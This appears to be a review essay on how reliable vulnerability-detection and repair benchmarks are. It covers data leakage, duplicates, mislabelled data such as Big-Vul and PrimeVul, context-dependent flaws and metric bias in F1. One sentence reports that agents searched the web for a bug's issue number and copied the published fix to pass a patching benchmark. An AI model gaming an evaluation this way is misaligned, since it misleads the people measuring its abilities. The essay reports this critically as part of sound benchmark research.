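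VulRepair repaired 38% of 449 functions with vulnerabilities of the dangerous types, which Fu and colleagues had presented as a sign of practical value. After the stricter removal from the test set, it repaired 6% of the 175 that were left. For out-of-bounds reads, the type of bug behind Heartbleed, the rate fell from 30% to 6.5%.

### Better models and better tests

The scores were low partly because there was little training data. When Yadav and Wilson first trained the models on about half a million ordinary bug fixes, VulRepair's score on the strictly reduced test set rose from 10.3% to 18.7%, and UniXcoder's from 6.2% to 26.1%.

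Some of that gain could be leakage again. Mastropaolo and colleagues saw a similar improvement from the same bug fixes, and illustrate it by printing a test function beside a bug fix from the additional data. Both are versions of `tty_set_termios_ldisc`, a function in the Linux kernel. They use different locking calls but need the same patch, so the additional data nearly contained the answer. A search for exact copies misses near-duplicates like this. Li (2025), reviewing Yadav and Wilson's paper, criticises it for relying on such a search and for leaving out newer models. For a later repair model from Fu's group, Yadav and Wilson also found exact copies of 511 of the 1,090 test functions in the bug-fix data used for pretraining.

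Repair systems have changed greatly since VulRepair. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, AI agents now patch real software without human help, and the best models, available only to selected partners, do it at expert level. Newer benchmarks such as *PATCHEVAL* (2025) run the patched program to check that the known attack fails and the ordinary tests still pass, so a correct patch no longer has to match the developers' code exactly.

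A bad patch can still pass tests that run the code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on the input `range(9.9, [])`. One possible patch rejects every mix of a number and another type. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a test that the developers added with their own fix catches the mistake. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs with such tests and found that models' patches passed the developers' tests much less often than they stopped the crash.

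Looking up solutions can also inflate these scores. Le and colleagues saw agents search the web for a bug's issue number and copy the published fix.

### Would a real tool meet duplicates too?

Developers often copy code, so a repair tool in everyday use would sometimes be given functions it had trained on. A test without duplicates is therefore arguably harder than real use. Allamanis recommends considering what data the tool will be used on. A program that makes deliberately obscured code readable will repeatedly be run on the same copied libraries, so its test should include them. A code-completion tool's test should leave out duplicates, because the tool helps people as they type, and they don't usually type out copied code by hand.

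Duplicates are realistic test cases for a repair tool if its job is to apply a known fix to other copies of the same code. If OpenSSL's developers had repaired only one of the two heartbeat functions, a tool that learned from that repair and applied it to the other function would have been very useful. A test of this ability would put earlier fixes in the training data and later-discovered copies in the test data, in about the proportion that occurs in practice. It would also compare the model with a simple search for matching code, which might do just as well.

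This doesn't justify the duplicates in VulRepair's dataset. Most seem to exist because two research groups recorded the same fix to the same function. Nobody needs a model to write that patch, because anyone still running the old version can install the official one. If the score is meant to show whether a model can repair a newly found vulnerability, the duplicates have to be removed.

### Duplicates in secret detection

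The objection has more force for secret detection, which is the search for passwords and keys that programmers have left in their code. A scanner that checks many projects will repeatedly find the same copied files. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a widely used collection of 97,479 possible secrets from GitHub. They compared the 200 characters on either side of each one. This surrounding text was identical to that of another sample in 69.3% of cases and nearly identical in a further 8.7%.

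They trained four models on a subset of 23,352 samples. In the first experiment they kept all the duplicates. In the second they kept one copy from each group of identical samples, and in the third they tested only on samples with no duplicate of either kind. The scores are Matthews correlations:

| Model | All duplicates | Exact copies removed | Unique test samples only | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
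| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 27% |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 16% |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 15% |
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 7% |

Soltaniani and Ghafari summarise this by saying that duplicates give "up to a 26% higher MCC", but that figure is the random forest's fall from 0.89 to 0.65 as a percentage of the higher score, rounded down. Duplicates raised the MCC by 37% relative to the lower score. Unique samples may also be inherently harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

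The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the largest drop. Its recall fell from 0.86 to 0.56, so it missed nearly half of the secrets in new code. Only half of its total drop came from removing exact copies, which suggests that removing them can still leave a lot of inflation. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, dropped about as much as the frozen GraphCodeBERT, in which only a small added classifier was trained on SecretBench, so pretraining alone didn't prevent the effect. The GraphCodeBERT version with all its parameters trained dropped the least, even though it had the most capacity to memorise.

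GraphCodeBERT is also one of the four models that Yadav and Wilson retested on repair. Its score fell by 86% when they removed the duplicates from the training data. The datasets and scoring differ, but the difference in task probably explains much of the contrast. General clues, such as a variable named `password`, can help a detector recognise a secret in unfamiliar code, but they don't help a model much when it has to reproduce another developer's patch word for word.

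## PrimeVul: a detector's score falls from 68% to 3%

Yadav and Wilson measured one artifact in VulRepair's dataset by deleting only the overlap. Ding and colleagues instead built a new dataset for function classification, PrimeVul. They took the commits behind four earlier datasets, relabelled the functions under stricter rules, removed copies, and split the result by date. A model with an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul scored 3% on PrimeVul. The dataset became a standard benchmark, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* still used it to compare detectors in September 2026.

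Ding and colleagues changed many things at once, and some of those changes would lower the score of even a detector that didn't rely on artifacts. The drop therefore doesn't show that artifacts produced nearly all of the 68%.

### How Ding and colleagues built the dataset

PrimeVul starts with the security-related commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul, merged into a collection that covers many programming languages. It excludes Devign because so many of Devign's commits are unrelated to security.

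Next, to remove copies, they deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text. If a function had the same hash before and after a commit, only its layout had changed, so they discarded it. They also discarded any function whose hash was already in the collection.

They then labelled the functions with two new rules. OneFunc calls a function vulnerable if it is the only one that a security commit changed. NvdCheck calls a function vulnerable if the vulnerability's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or if the description names the function's file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

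Heartbleed's fixing commit changed two functions, so OneFunc labels neither. But the database entry names the files `t1_lib.c` and `d1_both.c`, and the commit changed one function in each, so NvdCheck labels both as vulnerable. The zstd commit that gave Big-Vul one correct label and three wrong ones changed four functions, and its database entry names no function or file. Neither rule applies, so a dataset built this way leaves out the vulnerable function along with the three mislabeled ones.

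Ding and colleagues kept only commits in which at least one function met either rule. In these, they labelled the repaired versions and all unchanged functions safe. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 6,827 commits in 755 projects. The labels are much more accurate than Big-Vul's. When the team checked 50 functions per rule, 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NvdCheck labels were correct. The agent that Zhang and Chen used to run the code confirmed 92% of the labels it examined.

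The duplicate removal also worked, as *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* found no repeated pairs within PrimeVul. But it found that 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities are also in DiverseVul, so PrimeVul isn't a fair test for a detector trained on DiverseVul. Near-duplicates such as the two heartbeat functions would remain in PrimeVul, as they do in DiverseVul.

### Copies and training on future data

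Ding and colleagues sorted the functions by commit date. They used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from the same commit in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones.

Earlier datasets usually had random splits, so Ding and colleagues checked how many vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data, identical except for layout. The share was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. The copies in DiverseVul remained mainly because its builders hadn't stripped the layout before comparing fingerprints. Some of the copies in Big-Vul have contradictory labels, so not every copy raises a detector's score.

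A random split also lets a detector train on fixes from 2018 and then be tested on a flaw that developers fixed in 2012. In real use, the detector only has data from the past. The problem is clearest when functions from one commit end up in both the training and test data. The flaws in `tls1_process_heartbeat` and `dtls1_process_heartbeat` became public on the same day, so nobody could have trained a detector on one while the other was still undiscovered. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) found that this is common in the version of Big-Vul used for LineVul, where 37% of the vulnerabilities involve several functions, and 36% of those had functions in the training, tuning and test data at the same time.

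Sorting functions by date doesn't fully recreate the past, because labels change as well. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, point out that a vulnerable function is considered safe until somebody finds the flaw. A training set based on what people knew in 2013 would have labelled both heartbeat functions safe. Paramitha and colleagues rebuilt four datasets, three of them from projects in Big-Vul, as they would have looked in successive years. They trained five detectors on what people knew at each point and tested them on the following year. If the detectors were learning to recognise vulnerabilities, their scores should have risen as the data accumulated, but there was no consistent trend. PrimeVul avoids the worst of this problem because it dates a vulnerable function by its fix, which is roughly when the flaw became known.

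### A limit on false alarms, and pairs of functions

Ding and colleagues also introduced a measure that reflects how many false alarms developers will tolerate. A detector gives each function a score and flags those above a threshold the user picks. The measure is the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses when the threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.5%. On a project with 20,000 functions, this limit allows about 100 false alarms. A program that flagged functions at random within the same limit would miss 99.5% of the vulnerabilities.

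The PrimeVul paper also tests the detectors on 564 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. A detector can get both right (pair-correct), flag both as vulnerable, clear both, or get both wrong by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one.

### Results for StarCoder2 and GPT-4

StarCoder2 is an open model for code. Ding and colleagues further trained its 7-billion-parameter version as a detector, once on Big-Vul and once on PrimeVul.

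| | Big-Vul → Big-Vul | Big-Vul → PrimeVul | PrimeVul → PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% |
| Accuracy | 96.20% | 97.09% | 97.02% |
| Missed, at ≤0.5% false positives | 69.14% | 96.83% | 89.64% |
| Pairs: both right | 35.23% | 0.89% | 2.30% |
| Pairs: both flagged | 41.98% | 0.89% | 8.16% |
| Pairs: both cleared | 20.61% | 97.70% | 88.30% |
| Pairs: wrong way round | 2.18% | 0.53% | 1.24% |

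(The dataset before each arrow is the training data, and the one after it is the test.)

Four other models, some more than fifty times smaller, had similar results. Their F1 scores were 63–67% on Big-Vul, 2–6% when they were trained on Big-Vul and tested on PrimeVul, and 20–21% when they were trained and tested on PrimeVul.

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly while its F1 fell sharply, because it flagged almost nothing and a program that flags nothing is 97.3% accurate on this test. Together, the accuracy and F1 imply that the model trained on Big-Vul flagged about 80 of the 25,911 test functions, and that only about 12 of these were among the 695 vulnerable ones. The model trained on PrimeVul found about 85 of the vulnerable functions, with around 160 false alarms.

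Even on Big-Vul, the detector with an F1 of 68% missed 69% of the vulnerabilities when its false positive rate was limited to 0.5%. CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, had an F1 of 63% and missed 82%.

After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable functions in the pairs and 9.4% of their repaired versions, compared with roughly 0.6% of all safe functions. So it could recognise, to some extent, the kind of function that ends up needing a security fix, but it could barely tell whether the fix had already been made.

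Ding and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time. It got 5.1% of them right after seeing two worked examples and 12.9% when told to reason step by step. Random guessing got 22.7%, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 did no better than chance. This comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4 gave both versions the same answer in most pairs, usually "vulnerable", and such pairs earn no credit. When it reasoned step by step and gave two different answers, it was right in about 73 pairs and had the versions reversed in about 47. Guessing would split those pairs evenly on average, so GPT-4 probably had some ability to tell the versions apart, though far too little to be useful.

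These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer systems do better on the pairs. Comparing their scores with the 2024 figures requires care, since the set of pairs can differ. *VulAgent* (2025), for example, evaluates a system of several cooperating agents on 435 pairs.

### How much does the share of vulnerable functions matter?

Vulnerable functions make up about 6% of Big-Vul but only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. This matters because F1 depends on the share of vulnerable functions (*p*) as well as on the detector's recall (*r*) and false positive rate (*f*). *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for F1 at any share, which simplifies to:

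F1 = 2*rp* / (*p* + *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 6% of the functions are vulnerable, its precision is 66% and its F1 is about 0.63. If only 2.7% are vulnerable, the same detector finds fewer real flaws and raises slightly more false alarms, so its precision drops to 45% and its F1 to about 0.52.

The same calculation works for StarCoder2. If 5.8% of the functions in its Big-Vul test were vulnerable, as in the full dataset, its accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 2.2%. With those rates, its F1 on PrimeVul would have been around 56%, so the lower share of vulnerable functions explains about 12 points of the 65-point drop. For that share alone to bring F1 down to 3%, only about one function in 2,000 would have had to be vulnerable.

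Recall, which doesn't depend on the share of vulnerable functions, fell from about 70% to under 2%. With the threshold reset to allow a 0.5% false positive rate, StarCoder2 found 31% of the vulnerable functions on Big-Vul and 3% on PrimeVul, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the drop either.

Detectors trained on Big-Vul also fail on a balanced test. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* introduces BenchVul, a hand-checked set of vulnerable functions and their fixes, some of them written by AI. After training on a balanced version of Big-Vul, UniXcoder, a small code model, got 78% accuracy on held-out functions from the same dataset but only 52% on BenchVul, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 87% of the safe ones. StarCoder2 did the opposite on PrimeVul and labelled nearly every function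 safe. On unfamiliar code, a detector seems to default to one label, and the mix of labels in training probably influences which one.

Ding and colleagues tried to rule out class imbalance as the cause of the low scores by giving mistakes on vulnerable functions more weight in training. UniXcoder's F1 on PrimeVul rose a little, but its miss rate stayed around 90%. This suggests that the rarity of vulnerable functions in the training data wasn't the main problem. Vulnerable functions are also rare in the test set, which lowers F1 however the detector is trained.

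### Copies, labels and dates

Exact copies can't explain much of the fall. Even if StarCoder2 had found all of the 12.7% of vulnerable Big-Vul functions that have a copy in the training data, its recall on the rest would still have been about 66%. Croft and colleagues had also found that removing near-duplicates barely changed LineVul's score on Big-Vul.

Wrong labels have a larger effect. When Zhang and Chen corrected the Big-Vul test labels, LineVul's precision roughly halved and its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.59. But its recall didn't fall (0.81 before, 0.82 after), so this experiment gives no reason to think that wrong test labels could hide a recall of 2%.

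Zhang and Chen also trained and tested CodeT5 on a merged dataset with corrected labels and no exact copies, in which 3% of the functions were vulnerable. Its F1 was 42%. Ding and colleagues' version of CodeT5 got 20% when trained and tested on PrimeVul, which has almost the same share of vulnerable functions. So a detector can score higher than it does on PrimeVul even when labels are clean and vulnerabilities are rare, although the two teams' models and data differ in other ways.

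The effect of the split is harder to isolate. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* retrained LineVul with all the functions from each vulnerability on the same side of the split. LineVul's Matthews correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and its precision from 0.99 to 0.54, while its recall rose slightly. The retraining also changed the balance between vulnerable and safe examples, which could have caused some of these differences.

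Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, come closer to isolating the split. They divided one set of about 30,600 Java methods in several ways and trained the same models each time. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Random split | Separate projects | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
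| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

Three of the four models lost most or all of their score when they were trained on older vulnerabilities and tested on newer ones. DeepSeek-Coder lost almost nothing, which is odd given how badly it did on unfamiliar projects. The date split also puts about 40% of the methods in the test set, which leaves less training data and may explain part of the drop.

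Researchers had seen a similar effect earlier in a related task, predicting which disclosed vulnerabilities attackers would exploit. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) reports an F1 of 0.69 with a random split and 0.39 when the test set contained only vulnerabilities disclosed after the start of 2015.

### Is 3% or 18% the better comparison?

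The 3% comes from a detector trained on one dataset and tested on another. Large drops are normal in this situation. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested four detectors across four datasets, and none consistently kept its score on a different dataset. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which F1 was 49% on projects the models had trained on and 9.4% on new ones. PrimeVul's test functions are also newer than most of Big-Vul, which came out in 2020.

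Any detector will do worse on unfamiliar code, so part of the fall may be a limit of the model rather than a flaw in Big-Vul. But a detector that had learned to notice missing length checks should notice at least some of them in another project. StarCoder2 found only about 12 of 695, which suggests that most of what it had learned was specific to Big-Vul, such as coding habits in the dataset's main projects or the way its builders chose commits. That fits the earlier evidence from LineVul, which flagged many functions that were labeled "vulnerable" but had no flaw. The 3% is therefore good evidence that the Big-Vul score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

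The 3% score is a poor estimate of how much the artifacts inflate a score within one dataset. The 18% score is better for that, because StarCoder2 was trained and tested on a single dataset for both the 68% and the 18%. About 12 of the 50 points between those two scores come from the lower share of vulnerable functions. The other 38 or so are the combined effect of better labels, no exact copies, the split by date, and any difference in how hard the functions are. Less training data may also have contributed, since PrimeVul's training set has 5,574 vulnerable functions, compared with about 8,700 in an 80% split of Big-Vul.

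The published results aren't enough to divide those 38 points among their causes. Ding and colleagues could have isolated the effect of dates by also retraining on a random split of PrimeVul, but they don't report such a test. Judging from the experiments on LineVul and the Java models, labels and the split probably both matter a lot, and exact copies only a little.

There is also some evidence that PrimeVul is simply harder. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* reports that UniXcoder, trained on a balanced version of PrimeVul, got only 55% accuracy on held-out functions from the same dataset. On the C and C++ functions in BenchVul, the same detector got 71%, while the one trained on Big-Vul got 55%. So the detector had learned something from PrimeVul that carried over to other code, even though its score on PrimeVul was close to guessing. BenchVul's builders kept only functions whose flaw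 a reader can see without the rest of the program. PrimeVul's labelling rules don't require this, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for a model to judge a function by itself when the flaw depends on the rest of the program.

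## Functions judged without their context

Even a dataset with correct labels, no duplicates and a fair split by date would give a function classifier only one function at a time. Whether that function is vulnerable often depends on the code that calls it, the functions it calls, or a setting in another file. Risse and colleagues argue that the question usually can't be answered without this context, yet classifying single functions has become the standard test. Of the 81 papers they surveyed, 88% use it, and the share is 95% among papers from 2024.

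### A division by zero that depends on the caller

One of their examples is `ResizeOutputTensors`, a DiverseVul function from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running AI models on phones and other small devices. The function divides an array of numbers into `num_splits` equal parts. It first checks that the array's size is a multiple of that number:

`input_size % num_splits == 0`

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so the check itself divides by `num_splits`. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. The crash has a CVE number, and DiverseVul labels the function vulnerable.

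Someone who sees only this function can't know whether `num_splits` is ever zero, because its callers supply the value. If every caller rejected zero first, the same function would be safe. Risse and colleagues call such a vulnerability *context-dependent*.

To find out how common these are, they went back to the 300 functions whose labels they had checked, 151 of which really were vulnerable. Two researchers independently judged whether each flaw could be identified from the function's own code. They agreed in 98% of cases, and after discussing the rest they concluded that all 151 flaws depended on context. Depending on the dataset, the missing information was an argument like `num_splits` in 40–47% of cases and the behaviour of another function in 43–52%. Most of the remaining cases depended on global variables, macros or type definitions.

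*VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel example where the missing information is in another function. `npcm8xx_gpio_fw` calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking it. When memory runs out, `devm_kasprintf` returns a null pointer, and using it causes a crash. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified code like this as safe when given only the calling function. Adding the code of the called functions made the missing check visible. A larger model might have learned how `devm_kasprintf` behaves from its training data, so the amount of missing context also depends on the model.

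Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. With the 151 vulnerable functions included, nobody could classify 233 of the 241 functions (97%) with certainty from their code alone.

Certainty is a strict standard, though. Risse and colleagues made `HTTP_Clone`, a function from the web cache Varnish, vulnerable by having a caller pass it a null pointer. Many C functions that take a pointer would crash the same way, and no sensible reviewer would report them all. But a reviewer might well report `tls1_process_heartbeat` after reading it alone, because it copies as many bytes as an incoming message specifies. The reviewer would have to check that no earlier code validates the length to be certain, but the suspicion would be reasonable. The people who built BenchVul also found functions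 whose flaw a reader can see without the rest of the program. A good detector should therefore beat chance on single functions, but it can't be expected to get them all right. Risse and colleagues didn't measure how well an expert would do.

### A classifier that only counts words

Published detectors have reached an F1 of 0.96 on Big-Vul, which is odd if single functions contain so little of the necessary information. Risse and colleagues suspected that spurious features were responsible and tested this with a gradient boosting classifier, a simple model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its only input was the number of times each word occurred in a function.

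Such a classifier can't tell whether a program checks a length before or after using it. These two lines have identical word counts, but only the first is safe:

- `if (len > max) return; copy(buf, len);`
- `copy(buf, len); if (len > max) return;`

The table compares its F1 with the best published detector's. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every function, which follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

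| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The Big-Vul result is the most damaging. The word-count classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 after half an hour of training and testing on a laptop. A detector that was always right about the code would score at most 0.70 if 54% of the vulnerable labels are correct, as Croft and colleagues estimated, or 0.56 if 39% are, as Risse and colleagues found. The classifier must therefore have predicted many of the wrong labels too.

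On Devign, the word-count classifier's F1 is close to the best detector's, but flagging every function as vulnerable gives a slightly higher F1 than word counts do, so F1 isn't much use here. Accuracy is more informative. The word-count classifier got 63% of the functions right and the best detector got 68%, while labeling every function safe would get 52%.

Word counts didn't work on DiverseVul, perhaps because it has fewer spurious features or because its spurious features are too subtle for word counts to capture. Risse and colleagues don't claim to know which.

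The experiment shows that a program can score highly on Big-Vul without detecting vulnerabilities. The leading detectors may work differently, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge, because two programs can give the same answers for different reasons. But reliance on spurious features would explain this result and two others. Detectors trained on Big-Vul also flagged many functions that were mislabelled as vulnerable, and StarCoder2 found almost no vulnerabilities when researchers switched it from Big-Vul to PrimeVul.

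The file names in Juliet, the synthetic dataset, reveal the flaws much more obviously. The US National Security Agency (NSA) created Juliet, and its user guide, *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), explains the naming scheme. One file is called `CWE476_NULL_Pointer_Dereference__char_01.c`, and some names end in `_bad.cpp` or `_good1.cpp`. These names are convenient for people testing ordinary static analysers, which don't use them. But a language model can read them, so an agent that lists the files in a Juliet directory can learn the type of flaw before opening any. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, give this as one reason for testing their own vulnerability finder on real projects instead. The NSA's guide also warns that tools may catch flaws in Juliet's simple test cases that they would rarely catch in real code.

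### F1 follows the flag rate

Testing on pairs removes many of these shortcuts, because the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function come from the same project and share most of their words. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 language models this way. They ran seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on five published sets of pairs, one of them PrimeVul's, and on a larger set they pooled from several sources. They ran the other 61, all open models with at most 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. Each model received one function at a time and had to begin its answer with a verdict. It judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

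Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. Its rank correlation with pair-correct was only 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pooled pairs. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the seven models, but a program that flags everything would get the same score. Qwen3-Coder cleared both versions in 45% of the pairs and had the lowest F1, 0.52. Yet the two models got almost the same share of pairs right, 11% and 10%. F1 therefore overstates the difference between them at this task, because GPT-5.2 scored higher mainly by labeling code vulnerable more often.

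Cichoń and Dmitruk point to an even clearer case in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025). With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% but got only 1% of the pairs right.

### A null model that ignores the code

To work out how much of a score comes from the flag rate alone, Cichoń and Dmitruk use a null model, an imaginary detector with no ability at all. It flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code says. For one pair, it flags the vulnerable version with probability *p* and clears the repaired version with probability 1 − *p*. The two decisions are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

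- Both right: *p*(1 − *p*)
- Wrong way round: (1 − *p*)*p*
- Both flagged: *p*²
- Both cleared: (1 − *p*)²

The null model's pair-correct rate is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). It is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 25%, the same rate as coin flipping. At *p* = 0.9 it is 9%.

The null model's F1 rises steadily with its flag rate *p*. Half of the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, so the model's precision is always 1/2, and its recall is *p*. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*), which is 0.50 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.64 at *p* = 0.9. Raising the flag rate from 50% to 90% improves F1 but cuts pair-correct by nearly two thirds, although the detector ignores the code in both cases.

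So pair-correct also depends on the flag rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk correct for this with a *net score*, which is the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it gets the wrong way round. For the null model the two shares are equal, so its net score is zero at every flag rate.

The correction matters when comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Opus got 9% of the PrimeVul pairs right and Qwen3-8B got 17%, even though Opus is much stronger at most tasks.

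| Pairs | Model | Both right | Wrong way round | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul (200) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PrimeVul (200) | Qwen3-8B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Pooled set (1,000) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Pooled set (1,000) | Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

Qwen3-8B gave the two versions different answers more often than Opus did, but many of those answers were the wrong way round. If it sometimes changes its answer more or less at random, about half of those changes will be right by chance, and they will raise its pair-correct score. Subtracting the pairs it got the wrong way round corrects for this. On PrimeVul, the corrected scores are 0.05 and 0.06, a difference far too small to detect with 200 pairs. On the pooled set, Opus scores clearly higher after the correction. When it gave the two versions different answers there, it was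 right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B.

Neither model is good at the task. Averaged over the six sets, Opus has a net score of 0.114 and Qwen3-8B has 0.090, though Qwen3-8B is still well ahead on one set.

Opus flagged 63% of all functions in the pooled set. A null model that flagged each function independently at that rate would get 23% of the pairs right. Opus got only 18% right because it gave both versions the same answer in 80% of the pairs, compared with 53% for the null model. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have by judging each version independently. A model's answer therefore depends largely on the code that the versions share, and the few lines that the fix changed often make no difference.

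For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the highest was 0.22. The seven models that their makers had tuned for security work scored between −0.03 and 0.04. To check whether the test procedure could explain the low scores, Cichoń and Dmitruk had another model extract the verdict from the full answer. This changed pair-correct by only 0.001 for the median model, though it made a large difference for a few models whose explanations contradicted their stated verdicts.

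### Do the models know more than they say?

Such low scores could mean either that a function doesn't contain enough information to tell the versions apart, or that it does and the models fail to use it. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for evidence with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text). They trained the probe on labelled pairs from some projects and tested it on pairs from others. They counted a success when the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

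In the six models examined most closely, the probe succeeded on 81–82% of the pairs. The same models' written verdicts scored only 50–57% on this scale, with identical answers counted as half a success.

Much of the probe's success could have come from differences in code length. Fixes usually add code, so the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable would beat the probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, which length can't explain. A classifier using weighted word counts ranked 64% correctly.

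But the probe worked only for fixes that add code. On 125 pairs in which the fix shortened the function, the median probe scored 55%, which is close to chance. The probe may have learned to detect the checks that fixes typically insert rather than whether the code is safe, which would be a subtler kind of spurious feature. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one alone, because it requires no threshold for calling a function vulnerable.

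So the activations contain information that could improve the verdicts, at least when a fix adds code. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't test whether a model uses this information. To find out, they would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the verdict changed.

### Giving the model more of the program

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that missing context has led researchers to underestimate language models. One of its examples is `enl_ipc_get`, a function that assembles a long message from short pieces. The function kept the total length in a variable that couldn't hold numbers above 65,535. When a message was longer than that, the stored length wrapped around to a small number, so the function reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The fix gave the variable a larger type.

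Given only the repaired version, GPT-4o flagged that `erealloc`, the function that reserves the memory, could fail and return a null pointer. The standard function `realloc` can do this, but `erealloc` is the project's own version, and it stops the program if it fails. An ordinary test would count the warning as a false alarm, although the code GPT-4o was given did not show how `erealloc` handles failure.

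Missing context can also lead a model to give the right answer for the wrong reason. GPT-4o called the original version of the function vulnerable because the incoming text might be shorter than 12 bytes. The program guarantees at least 12 bytes, and the real flaw was elsewhere, but a yes-or-no test would mark the answer correct. *DREA* (2026) found that 26–55% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts rested on flawed reasoning. This happened even when the system could search the whole repository, so more context alone doesn't solve the problem.

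Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs, giving them the code of called functions, type definitions and other relevant context, and had GPT-4o check whether each explanation identified the real flaw. With isolated functions and simple verdicts, most models were 50–55% accurate, and small and large models performed similarly. With context and checked explanations, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was 67% accurate and got 37% of the pairs right, and larger models did noticeably better than smaller ones.

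This improvement can't be attributed to context alone, because the scoring changed at the same time. When a model flagged a repaired function because of an unrelated problem, Li and colleagues didn't immediately count it as a mistake. They told the model to disregard that problem and look again. Their prompt also described the type of weakness to look for and marked the statements that might be involved, which are hints that someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have.

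Scoring alone can make a large difference. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 pairs from vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. The model still saw only one function at a time, but it could list several possible problems and had to explain each one. It got a pair right if at least one of its explanations for the vulnerable version matched the known flaw and none of its explanations for the repaired version did. With three prompts, it got 26, 27 and 33 pairs right, or 52–66%.

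These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% that Opus 4.8 scored on PrimeVul. Liu and Böhme checked by hand that each function contained the cause of the flaw, and their sample covers ten programming languages and relatively few memory errors. But the gap is too large to read the 9% as the share of vulnerabilities a strong model can recognise in a single function.

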